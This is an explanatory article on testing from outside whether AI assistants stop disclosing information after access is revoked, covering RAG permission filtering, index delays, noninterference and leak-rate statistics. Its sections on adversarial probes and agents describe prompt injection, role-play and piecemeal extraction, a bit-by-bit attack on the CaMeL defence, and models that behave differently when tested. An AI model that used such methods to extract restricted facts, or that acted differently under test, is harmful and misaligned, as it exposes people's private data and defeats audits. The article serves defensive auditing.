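# Testing from outside whether a deployed AI assistant still respects changed permissions

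## What an assistant must do when a permission is withdrawn

Most AI assistants combine a language model with a search function, and many also have a memory of past conversations and tools for acting in other software. Companies connect them to internal documents and mailboxes, while consumer products read web pages, uploaded files and the user's chat history. Permission to see this material can be withdrawn, as when a manager restricts a file, an employee leaves a project, or someone asks a company to erase their data. This is called revocation. Afterwards, the assistant's answers must not reveal the restricted information to anyone who is no longer allowed to have it, a requirement called non-disclosure. Testing this from outside means asking the assistant questions and reading its answers, without seeing how it produces them.

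### From question to answer

In a hypothetical case, a company's assistant can search its shared documents, including the personnel file of an employee named Dana, which records that she is on leave for a heart condition. On Monday, the human resources department removes her team's access to the file. On Tuesday, a teammate asks the assistant why Dana is away.

The system must first establish who is asking. Microsoft states that its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, reaches only data that the signed-in user may see. The mechanics are easier to follow in Azure AI Search, a Microsoft search service on which companies can build their own assistants. The assistant passes the service a token that identifies the user. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the service turns that token into a filter (the user's ID, the user's groups, any storage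 roles), compares it with the permissions stored beside each document, and lets a document through if at least one entry matches.

Those stored permissions are a copy. They sit in the index, the searchable copy of the documents, and Microsoft warns that a change at the source affects search results only after the index has synchronised. Tuesday's answer may therefore depend on whether the index has refreshed since Monday. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes the same gap in a pipeline that Microsoft engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files. A user who has lost access may still see the content until the next run, and the customer accepted a bounded delay. *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed* (Zeeshan, 2025) suggests that this also happens in practice. Microsoft's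 support staff told Zeeshan the delay was 24 to 48 hours.

The next step is retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for a question and the model writes its answer from them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before any question arrives, the system cuts each document into passages, or chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the teammate's question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and picks the nearest chunks, which a second model may then re-order. Because the system fetches chunks rather than files, a restriction on a file must also apply to every chunk of it. Microsoft notes, for instance, that if the pipeline fails to copy a file's sensitivity label onto each chunk, the filter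 does not catch references to those chunks. If a chunk of Dana's file appears in the results, it has been exposed, even if the answer doesn't use it.

The system then puts the chunks, the question and the developer's standing instructions into the model's context, which is the text it reads. Microsoft's engineers advise filtering before retrieval because a filter that runs afterwards acts on text that has already reached the application. The model draws on both its context and its training to write the answer, and the answer may not show which of the two a statement came from.

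Finally, the answer goes back to the teammate, often with citations that link to documents. If it mentions the heart condition, the assistant has leaked it. Citations help to trace a leak, but a missing citation is weak evidence that a source wasn't used. OpenAI says in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the list of sources under a personalised reply may not show every factor that shaped it. The exchange also remains after the teammate has read it. Copilot, for example, stores it in the user's chat history, so a leaked fact then exists in one more place.

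### Where the fact survives

If the human-resources department goes further and deletes the file, the index may still hold the chunks and their embeddings until it is updated. Mu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the original text from embeddings. Sensitive information can also remain in the assistant's earlier answers. In *SoK*, a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) note that a later question can bring these answers back from logs, conversation histories and caches (stores of earlier results, kept to save time), sometimes for a different user.

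ChatGPT can save a detail from a conversation as a separate memory. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete that memory, and deleting the memory does not remove the detail from past chats. A user who wants the detail gone has to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

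Summaries are easy to overlook. The customer in the Microsoft engineers' project wanted briefings for several groups of users, written from a large body of sensitive documents. Each briefing is a new document with its own readers, so restricting its source file does not by itself restrict the briefing.

A file is hardest to remove from the model itself, if the model was ever trained on it. Training leaves traces in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. The dependable way to remove the file's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model.

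How much of this a revocation reaches depends on its kind.

| Revocation | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source file | The file, then the index once it refreshes | Back-ups, caches, past conversations, saved memories, summaries, model weights |
| Changing the access list or sensitivity label | Who may open the file, then search results once the index has copied the change | The indexed text, and every copy outside the index |
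| Hiding a site from search and Copilot | Whether its files surface in organisation-wide search | Permissions, the indexed text, direct access to the files |
| Disconnecting an app from the assistant | Future reading from that app | Past conversations that already used its content |
| Telling the assistant not to mention something | Later personalised replies | The chat, file or email where the detail came from |
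| Asking a company to erase personal data | Whatever the company finds and has no legal ground to keep | Data under a legal exception, back-ups awaiting overwriting, possibly model weights |

Hiding a site from Copilot's searches is easily mistaken for changing its permissions. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting for sites in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system, that keeps their files out of Copilot's general searches. Anyone with access can still open the files, and they stay in the index. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting can take over a week to take effect. It also had an exception for files that a user had recently handled, which Microsoft has since taken steps to remove, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). A tester who ran the same question before and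 after that update might see different results even if no administrator had changed anything.

Erasure requests are different because a company may lawfully refuse some of them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal duties to keep records. Before calling an answer a leak, a tester therefore needs to know what the company was required to erase. In the same investigation, half of the responding authorities had concerns about back-ups, where many companies wait for a new copy to overwrite the old one. Some companies also masked part of a record when they should have deleted or properly anonymised it.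 Bogen and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether the right to erasure extends to trained models.

### Deleting, not using and not disclosing

"Forgetting" covers at least three duties, though people often speak of it as one. A company can fulfil any of them while failing another.

Deleting a record means destroying the stored copies. Ceasing to use it means keeping it out of the process that produces answers. Ceasing to disclose it means ensuring that no answer conveys what it contained to someone who is not permitted to know it. If a manager asks the assistant for a promotion shortlist and it ranks Dana lower because of the file, without mentioning her health, it has used the record without disclosing it. If the company destroys the file and every backup, but the assistant tells the teammate about the heart condition from a saved conversation, it has disclosed the information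 even though the record was deleted. Deletion was not the aim in the Monday case, because human resources still needs the file and the duty applies only to people who have lost access.

Bogen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models, between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and show that neither guarantees the other. In their example of removal without suppression, a developer takes one person's data out of the training set and trains a new model from scratch. The new model has still learned from data about many similar people. If someone gives it a few public details about the person whose data was removed, such as an address and an age, it can generalise from the others to a sensitive statement about that person's health.

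A filter that blocks a statement at the output leaves the information in the model's weights, where it may still affect other answers or come out under unusual questioning. The filter also has to recognise the forbidden content to block it, so the system may need to keep some information about what it is meant to withhold. This may be acceptable if the duty is only not to disclose the information, but it would not satisfy a law that required removing it from the training data.

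### Records and facts

Access controls act on records (documents or pages), but people usually want to keep facts confidential, meaning statements that an answer can disclose. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026), which introduces the Forgetting-by-Design audit, illustrates this mismatch with a single document. The document states that Alice works at Acme Corp, that Bob is her colleague, and that Alice has Condition X. The first two statements are harmless, but a new policy forbids the assistant to disclose the third.

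If a user asks for Alice's medical condition, the assistant should abstain, either by refusing or by saying that it lacks sufficient evidence. If the user asks who Bob is, the assistant should answer that he is Alice's colleague, and it may cite the document. The assistant could fail by disclosing the condition in reply to the first question. It could also fail by answering the question about Bob correctly and then adding that Alice has Condition X, citing a document it is allowed to cite. A test that only checked the citations for forbidden documents would miss the second failure.

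Blocking the whole document is a poor remedy because it also blocks the harmless statements and does nothing about the same fact in an email or a web page. Finding the right documents also takes work. Tavakoli and Sanderson want every request translated into a fixed list of identifiers that includes duplicates, redirects and alternative names, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a page that turns up later is restricted.

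Before asking any questions, the tester has to decide whether repeating restricted information counts as a leak when a permitted document also contains it. Otherwise the same answer could pass one week and fail the next. Suppose the team calendar, which Dana's teammate may read, lists her cardiology appointment. Under Tavakoli and Sanderson's default rule, an assistant that repeats this has leaked it if the policy forbids the fact, whatever other evidence supports it. They also allow a looser rule, which counts a disclosure only when no permitted document supports it, but insist on reporting the two separately. The strict rule fits a policy that forbids the statement itself. For a plain access change, the looser rule seems closer to what the administrator meant, because removing access to one file does not make the calendar secret.

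### Four kinds of deployment

Where a leak is likeliest depends on how the assistant is put together. Tavakoli and Sanderson distinguish four common designs.

The Dana case uses the most common workplace design, in which a general-purpose model works with private company documents it has never trained on. The model has probably not memorised anything about Dana, so the main danger is inconsistent access control, such as an outdated permission in the index, a chunk without its label, or a restricted file among the citations.

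For an assistant that searches the public web, revocation usually means removing a page from the search results, but the model may have trained on that page years ago. Even if retrieval correctly excludes the page, the answer can still contain facts from it, perhaps with a link to another page that does not support them.

A company may also fine-tune a model (train it further) on private material and then connect it to a private document store. The same fact can then be in both the index and the model's weights. If the fact appears in an answer after the company has deleted the document containing it, the tester has to work out which of the two it came from, because refreshing the index won't remove it from the weights.

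The last design is the agent, an assistant that uses tools to read mail, query databases or take several steps without supervision. Restricted text can pass through a tool's input or output, or from one tool to another, without appearing as a search result. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message and the model follows them, for example by sending private data elsewhere. An agent's final answer may be the least informative thing to check, and Tavakoli and Sanderson want the record of its tool actions checked too.

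### Who can see what

A black-box test uses only what the system serves to a user. Tavakoli and Sanderson include the ranked search results, the citations and the answer, and exclude internal logs, hidden instructions and model weights. An assistant need not display its search results, however, and with many products the tester will have only the answer and a few links. A white-box test can also use the prompts, logs, components and model weights. A grey-box test uses some of this internal evidence. For example, the "elevated read" in Azure AI Search lets an authorised administrator list every document in the index regardless of permissions, which shows whether Dana's file is still there. But Microsoft does not allow elevated reads for the separate operation that retrieves material from a knowledge base, so they cannot reproduce every search that an assistant makes.

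The customer, meaning the company that runs the assistant on its own documents, is the outsider best placed to run this test. It knows what the file contains, can sign in with an account that has the teammate's permissions, and can restrict the file and ask the assistant again. It may have grey-box access to its index, but generally not to the model supplier's weights or caches.

Unlike the customer, whose powers are technical, a regulator has legal powers. Under the GDPR, authorities can order erasure and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, they may see little of how an organisation's systems behave. In the EDPB investigation, 32 authorities relied largely on a questionnaire, in which 764 organisations described their own procedures. Several authorities said that their enforcement often starts with an individual complaint.

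That makes the affected person's evidence important, but it is hard to get. Dana would recognise the fact in any wording, but she may well have the right to read her own file, so an answer given to her account doesn't show what her teammate would receive. If the assistant is a public one that searches the web, she can ask it herself, though she won't learn whether the answer came from a page or from the model's training.

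A researcher can usually get an ordinary account on a public product and add documents they created. They can also build a replica from open components and inspect every part, but they would then be studying a different system from the product people use.

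## What a black-box test can prove about non-disclosure

For a single question, non-disclosure simply means that the assistant does not tell Dana's teammate about the heart condition. It is harder to define for every question the teammate might ask, in a way that a test could confirm or refute. Computer security had such a definition long before language models existed.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. Checking this requires two runs from the same starting point, one with the full sequence of commands that everyone has given the system and one with the first group's uses of those certain commands removed. The second group must see the same output both times.

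Their example is a file that did not exist when the system started. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it may not interfere with a certain user, the system must tell that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone has since done to it. Even a refusal such as "I'm not allowed to show you Dana's medical file" therefore fails if the assistant would have replied differently had there been no such file.

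The definition also covers permissions that change. Goguen and Meseguer's model includes a table of who may do what and commands for granting and withdrawing permissions, and a requirement can depend on the table's current contents. A requirement can therefore take effect on Monday, when human resources removes the team's access.

Their machines were deterministic, however, so the same history always produced the same output. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and two identical questions can get different answers from identical documents. The requirement then has to apply to the probabilities of the answers, an idea that *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) credits to Gray. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, adopt a probabilistic version for AI agents for the same reason. For an assistant, it comes to this:

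P(answer | q, e, r) = P(answer | q, e, r′)

Here q is the question, e is everything else that shapes the answer (the model, its settings, the permitted documents), and r and r′ are any two versions of the restricted record. For a user without permission, each possible answer must have the same probability whichever version is in the store. If someone replaces "heart condition" with "knee operation" in Dana's file, the probability of each answer her teammate might receive should not change.

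This standard is very hard to meet. Garby and colleagues prove their version for programs in a language they designed, whose interpreter labels every piece of data and tracks where it goes. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents that use tools, treats probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it.

### Why one answer is not enough to show interference

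Suppose the teammate asks for help planning next month's work, and the assistant suggests giving Dana nothing stressful. Nobody reading that answer could tell whether the file had influenced it.

The customer could find out by building two copies of the system, identical except that Dana's file mentions a heart condition in one and a knee operation in the other. It would then ask each copy the same question 200 times from an account without access to the file. If the suggestion appears in 80 answers from the first copy and 10 from the second, the file is affecting answers it shouldn't, even though none of them mentions Dana's health.

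Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why the second copy is necessary. An inspector can check some security policies against a single run of a system. For access control, the inspector confirms that whoever requested each operation in the run had the right to it. Noninterference, however, applies to the whole set of possible runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in others. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a hyperproperty.

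If the system is deterministic, one pair of runs with different outputs proves a violation. If its answers are partly random, one differing pair isn't enough, because the same file could have produced both answers. The tester has to compare frequencies, and small differences take many questions to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate requires about 3,700 questions on each side.

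Checking which answers are possible isn't enough either. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs can occur whatever the secret is, so the list of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three. A later version that always outputs the secret would produce only outputs the first version could have produced, yet it would reveal the secret every time. An update that only makes an assistant more consistent could expose secrets in a similar way.

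This kind of experiment can miss information disclosed through copies. Suppose the assistant wrote a briefing from Dana's file last month, and the tester now changes the file but not the briefing. Both systems may then mention the heart condition equally often, so the comparison finds no difference. To detect the disclosure, the tester has to change the file before the assistant writes the briefing and then repeat everything that followed. Goguen and Meseguer's definition implies this because it is stated in terms of whole histories.

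Paired runs of this kind also need someone who can rewrite the restricted record, usually the customer. Asking the same questions before and after a revocation is a different experiment, because the permission changes rather than the record, so the answers *should* differ.

Exact equality may be too much to ask, even for a customer with full control. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, note that a simple password checker violates noninterference because it reveals whether a guess was right. They propose limiting how much a system leaks, for instance by capping how much a change in the secret can alter the probability of an output. They also give methods for estimating such quantities from repeated runs of a black box. A company would still have to decide how large a difference it can accept.

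### When the record has no influence and the fact still comes out

An assistant can satisfy noninterference and still disclose a protected fact if the model learned it in training. In an example from Tavakoli and Sanderson, the operator has deleted a page giving someone's birthplace, but the assistant still states the birthplace after retrieving only permitted pages. This satisfies noninterference because the assistant would give the same answer if the deleted page had said something different.

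The reverse happened in the planning example, where the file influenced the advice but no answer disclosed the condition. A refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant says "no" when the teammate asks whether Dana has a broken leg or a back injury, but "I can't discuss that" when asked about her heart, the teammate can infer that she probably has a heart condition. A detector that searches each answer for the words "heart condition" might miss this.

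The applicable requirement depends on why someone withdrew permission. An administrator who restricts a file normally wants its contents to make no difference to people outside the permitted group, and noninterference describes that aim well. Noninterference still lets the assistant repeat the same information from a calendar those people may read. It is stricter than access control, which only requires each operation to match the user's rights.

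A duty to keep someone's health or criminal record confidential is closer to fact-level non-disclosure, because it concerns the statement itself, mostly regardless of where the assistant found it. The same goes for a leaked password. Tavakoli and Sanderson also read Europe's right to be forgotten this way. In their view, the request concerns information about a person, and the web addresses it lists only show where that information appears. The GDPR's duty to erase goes further and also covers the stored copies.

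When a study is retracted or a licence expires, the facts in the source may not be secret. Noninterference fits these cases better than non-disclosure because the problem is the assistant's continued reliance on the source. Licences can also impose a duty that neither requirement covers. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, describes a case where subscribers may lawfully retrieve a book but the operator must still prevent the model from reproducing whole chapters. A test for that duty has to compare the assistant's wording with the book's.

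Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of training data from a finished model. The goal is often a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. This is close to noninterference, where the secret is the training record. The retrained model that Bogen and colleagues describe would meet this standard, but it could still infer the sensitive fact from data about similar people. Goguen and Meseguer stated in 1982 that their approach did not deal with secrets that a user can infer from authorised information.

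### One leak against many clean answers

If the policy is that no answer may ever disclose the fact, one leak shows that the assistant has broken it, but no number of clean answers can show that the assistant will never leak. Clarkson and Schneider make the general point that an observer who can restart a black box as often as they like can learn some of what the system can do, but not that there is anything it can't do.

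Experiments on unlearning show that a clean answer can be misleading. Researchers often test a model by having it always choose the most probable next word, which produces one fixed answer per question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that unlearning methods that seemed to work under this test leaked information when the model sampled its words at random, as deployed models usually do.

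In *Leak@k* (2025), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues asked the same questions repeatedly and found that the chance of at least one leak rose sharply with the number of samples, across almost all the methods and settings they tried. For example, one question asked for the new number of a bus route in Poland, which was 669. Three models that were supposed to have forgotten the news story gave irrelevant text as their most probable answer, but each produced 669 within 64 random samples. The researchers suggest that random sampling can occasionally pick the first word or digit of the secret, after which the model assigns much higher probability to the rest.

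The bus route example also shows that a correct answer doesn't prove a leak, since a model can produce it without retaining the forgotten story. A comparison model, retrained without the material the others were meant to forget, also produced 669 within 64 samples. The answer may have been a guess, since the old route was 666, or it may have come from another source.

To attribute a leak to the restricted data, the tester has to rule out lucky guesses and other sources. An assistant that knows nothing about a fact but has a 1% chance of guessing it on each try has a 47% chance of guessing it at least once in 64 tries. Yes-or-no questions are worse, because a blind guess is right about half the time. Planted facts, which a later section covers, largely solve the guessing problem because they are too odd to guess. The source matters less if the policy forbids the statement wherever it came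 from, but a lucky guess is still poor evidence that the company has failed to control its data.

The asymmetry also depends on the policy being absolute. If a company tolerates a low rate of leaks, as some may in practice, a single leak proves much less. Kaur works through a 520-question test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If the test finds no failures, the lower rate becomes about 14 times more likely relative to the higher one than it was before. One failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate should have produced around five failures.

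### How much zero leaks can rule out

Clean answers do put a ceiling on the leak rate. Suppose each probe has the same probability p of producing a leak, and the outcome of one probe doesn't affect another. The chance that n probes all come back clean is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean result would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, the tester rules out any p for which the chance of a clean result is below 5%. The ceiling is the value at which it is exactly 5%:

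(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than a few dozen probes the ceiling is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 300 clean probes, the leak rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean probes, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The 5% means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, a result this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the assistant is safe. A tester who accepts weaker evidence needs fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same formula to control software trained by trial and error, gives an example with 90% confidence and a ceiling of 5% that takes only about 45 clean runs.

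At a leak rate of 0.1%, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day would leak 100 times a day if every question asked about a restricted fact, as the probes do. If only one question in 1,000 comes near a restricted fact, the assistant gets 100 such questions a day and leaks about once every ten days. A company needs a rough estimate of the share of questions that come near restricted facts before it can say whether 3,000 probes are enough.

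Small tests often miss leak rates that matter. Tavakoli and Sanderson built a replica in which the assistant still disclosed the fact in 0.5% of 1,000 probes after they had deleted the documents. A tester who ran only 100 probes against a system with that leak rate would see no leak about 61% of the time. Ordinary testing can't reliably detect very rare leaks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe answer with a probability of one in a million, which ten responses per question will almost never reveal.

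If the tester sees any leaks, the simple formula no longer applies. Scholten and colleagues use a standard extension, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on the chance of a leak for any number of observed leaks and reduces to the formula above when there are none. They calculate it for one fixed question asked many times, so the limit applies only to that question, and another wording could behave quite differently. To learn about a pool of questions, the tester should draw a fresh one at random for each probe.

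The ceiling assumes that the probes are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. A tester who writes 12 questions and 25 paraphrases of each has 300 probes, but paraphrases tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of probes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 probes are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the final figure. Caching can reduce the effective number of probes even further, since 300 repetitions count as only one probe if the assistant stores its first answer and returns it every time.

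The measured rate also depends on what the tester counts. Kaur cites the report that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five answers to each. Four prompts produced at least one answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but outsiders can't work out the rate per answer because they don't know how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. For one of the four prompts, about half were. Users receive answers, so they would care about the rate per answer.

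### Questions that would not have worked anyway

A clean result is strong evidence only if the probes could have drawn out the fact. Some probes are too vague, and some get an incomplete answer even when the user has permission to see the fact. The tester can measure how often the probes work by running the same ones from an account with permission. The share that draws out the fact from that account is the elicitation rate, s.

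Let d be the share of probes on which the protection fails, so that the assistant treats an unauthorised user like a permitted one. A leak then requires two things: the protection fails, and the question works. The probability of a leak is d × s, and the ceiling from the last section applies to that product. Dividing by s gives the ceiling for d alone:

d ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or roughly 3/(ns)

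If only half the probes can bring out a fact the assistant has access to, 300 clean results rule out failure rates above 2%, rather than the 1% calculated by assuming every probe works. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's replica, only 17% of the probes brought out the fact before it was deleted. At that rate, 300 clean results would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean probes if all would work | If half would work | If 17% would work |
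|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 1,760 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 17,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 176,000 |

The elicitation rate, s, is an estimate. If 30 of 50 probes work from the permitted account, s is probably between 46% and 72%, and a cautious tester would use the lower figure.

Even after the correction, relatively few probes can quite reliably detect a failure that affects every probe, whereas occasional failures take many more. If the index hasn't refreshed since Monday, for example, the assistant may treat the whole team as though it still had access, so that d is 100%. With an elicitation rate of 60%, the chance that four varied probes would all miss the failure is then less than 3%. Even at 17%, 17 probes are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

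This calculation assumes that a probe works as often after a failure as it did with permission, which is doubtful. With permission, the assistant may have the whole file in its context. After a deletion, the fact may remain only in the model's weights, where the same questions could bring it out far less often. The assistant may also have instructions to avoid the subject, which it follows most of the time. In both cases, the measured s is too high and the corrected ceiling is too low. The formula also assumes that the protection fails as often on questions that work as on those that don't. The calculation is also wrong if the protection fails mainly on strangely worded questions that rarely bring out the fact.

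Kaur similarly argues that a clean result from any AI safety test means little unless the tester has tried the method on a model known to have the problem, and finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its method detects the problem in such a model. If a model detects the test and behaves differently, even this check overstates the method's success rate. The false-alarm rate also matters, because a method that produces the "secret" from 90% of leaking assistants and 90% of sound ones can't distinguish between them.

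### Sampled questions and adversarial ones

The ceiling applies only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose a tester asks 3,000 variations of "Why is Dana away?" and gets no leak. A colleague then asks the assistant to draft a get-well card, and the draft mentions Dana's heart condition. The 3,000 clean results are still valid, but they don't establish how often the assistant leaks when asked to write a card.

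More probes from the same list won't fix this. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of questions places no limit on the leak rate for another set, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. There is evidence that they often aren't. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

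A customer can do better by drawing probes at random from questions its employees have actually asked, with the names changed to fit the restricted file. The ceiling then applies to ordinary use, as long as people keep asking similar questions. An outsider has no such log and must guess what employees ask. A random sample of ordinary questions also doesn't cover someone who is trying to get the information.

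Adversarial probes can uncover leaks that random questions would almost never hit. In these probes, a person or another AI system looks for a wording that gets the assistant to reveal the fact, and adapts after each reply. They might switch languages, set up a role-play, or ask for the fact in pieces. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur supposes that an adversarial campaign succeeds against 90% of leaking systems and wrongly reports a leak in 10% of sound ones. One campaign that finds no leak then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a leak in a test that tries to distinguish a leak rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

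An attacker can also learn more by trying repeatedly. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw in CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, that lets an outsider see whether the security policy blocked an attempt. Each observation reveals only a yes or no, but the system allows repeated attempts, so an attacker who chooses each one based on the last result can recover the entire secret, one bit at a time. An audit that scores each answer separately could mark every attempt as clean.

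Adversarial testing reveals little about how often ordinary users will meet a leak. If an expert finds one after a hundred attempts, that doesn't imply a 1% leak rate, because the expert was steering towards a leak. The attempts also aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person and no shared notes. By the same formula as before, ten campaigns that find no leak still leave up to a 26% chance that the next one will find one.

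A campaign by skilled testers costs far more than a list of questions, and if it finds no leak, that may only be because the testers weren't good enough. The customer can check this by switching off the access filter in a test copy and giving that copy to some of the testers without telling them. If most of them fail to find the fact there, a failure to find it in the real system is only weak evidence that the system won't disclose it.

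## Before-and-after experiments on document retrieval

After a revocation, an assistant's answer may omit the withdrawn material only because the question never drew it out, or because the assistant has stopped answering questions of every kind. To check for both problems, the auditor in the Forgetting-by-Design audit asks the same questions before and after the revocation, covering both withdrawn and still-permitted material. Tavakoli and Sanderson presented the audit at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in July 2026.

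Few studies of RAG security measure disclosure directly. *Protection Is Not One Event* sorts 118 studies of defences by what the researchers measured. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed from the system. Others measured, for example, whether a filter kept restricted documents out of the search results, which does not show what the answers disclosed.

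### From a request to a log

The auditor first turns the request into a fixed list of records. For a target page t, the list is

Cl(t) = {t} ∪ Redirect(t) ∪ Alias(t)

For each page the assistant may no longer use, the auditor lists the page itself, every address that forwards to it, and every other name the system uses for it. For the Wikipedia page of a singer, Ana Reyes, the list might also include a copy stored under her stage name. If the policy forbids only one statement, the auditor can give that statement its own identifier and leave the rest of the page available.

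The auditor then writes two lists of questions. The first contains revoked probes, each targeting one withdrawn fact that the auditor specifies in advance, such as Reyes's birth in Porto. The second contains lawful questions, which are matched controls that the assistant should still be able to answer. Before scoring the lawful questions, the auditor removes any whose page overlaps with the revoked records, because the revocation is meant to make those pages unavailable.

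Tavakoli and Sanderson use four types of probe. A direct probe asks about the fact outright ("Was Ana Reyes born in Porto?"). A paraphrased probe asks about it in other words, perhaps using her stage name. An evidence-seeking probe asks for sources, which may bring up a revoked page as a citation. An adversarial probe pressures the assistant, for instance by piling up instructions or asking again after a refusal.

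The auditor puts every question to the system in three states, starting with the system as it was before the revocation. In the deleted state, the operator has removed the revoked records and rebuilt the index. In the filtered state, the original index stays in place, but a filter removes the revoked records from each list of results and moves the next permitted ones up to fill the gaps. The model, prompts, settings and scoring rules stay the same throughout. The deleted state tests whether a fact can remain available without its record. The filtered state more closely resembles what happens when an administrator restricts a file that other people still need.

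For each question, the auditor saves the records the system passed to the model, in the order they were passed, along with the answer, its citations and whether the assistant abstained. Some systems also display a longer list of candidate records, which the auditor can keep for diagnosis.

### What the auditor calculates

The main measures come from simple counts. N is the number of revoked probes.

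| Measure | Formula | What the letters stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval exposure | E / N | E: probes with a revoked record among the top k results |
| Answer leakage | L / N | L: probes whose answer discloses the revoked fact |
| Abstention | B / N | B: probes on which the assistant abstains |
| Citation coverage | C / (N − B) | C: answers with at least one citation that software can read |
| Unsupported disclosure | U / N | U: leaks that no permitted source supports |
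| Loss of lawful utility | 1 − M₁ / M₀ | M₀ and M₁: retrieval score on lawful questions, before and after |

The retrieval score M is the mean reciprocal rank. A lawful question scores 1 if the right page comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if the page is outside the top ten. M is the average over the lawful questions, usually multiplied by 100. Because M depends only on the search results, it can be perfect even if the model refuses to answer.

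Tavakoli and Sanderson want auditors to identify abstentions before looking for leaks, and to state the denominator they used. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses more often could seem to cite its sources better because fewer of its answers are counted. They also suggest weighting leaks by severity, so that disclosing someone's diagnosis counts for more than disclosing a job title.

### How a clean citation list can accompany a leak

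Suppose the operator deletes Reyes's page and someone asks where she was born. The search returns a page about her second album and another about a music festival. The assistant answers that she was born in Porto and links to the album page, which doesn't mention her birthplace.

Tavakoli and Sanderson use the term "misleading attribution" for an answer that discloses a restricted fact but cites only a permitted page, which makes the fact appear sourced. Retrieval exposure in this case is zero. To detect it, they use a second language model that judges whether one text implies another, with a threshold fixed in advance at 0.80.

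If the assistant cites no page, the auditor can use a second version of the unsupported-disclosure measure, which compares the answer with the permitted pages that the system gave the model. If none of those pages states the birthplace, it probably came from the model's training or a guess. If the festival page states it, the disclosure has permitted support and counts as a leak under the strict rule but not under the looser one.

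### The test on Wikipedia

Tavakoli and Sanderson demonstrated the protocol on FEVER, a public collection of factual claims linked to relevant Wikipedia pages. Their search function was BM25, a long-established method that ranks pages by the words they share with the question. It passed ten results to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, with instructions to cite evidence where possible and to return a fixed phrase when no permitted page supported an answer. They ran 1,000 revoked probes and 8,268 lawful questions.

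| Measure | Before revocation | After deletion | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Abstention | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Citation coverage | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Lawful retrieval score (out of 100) | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

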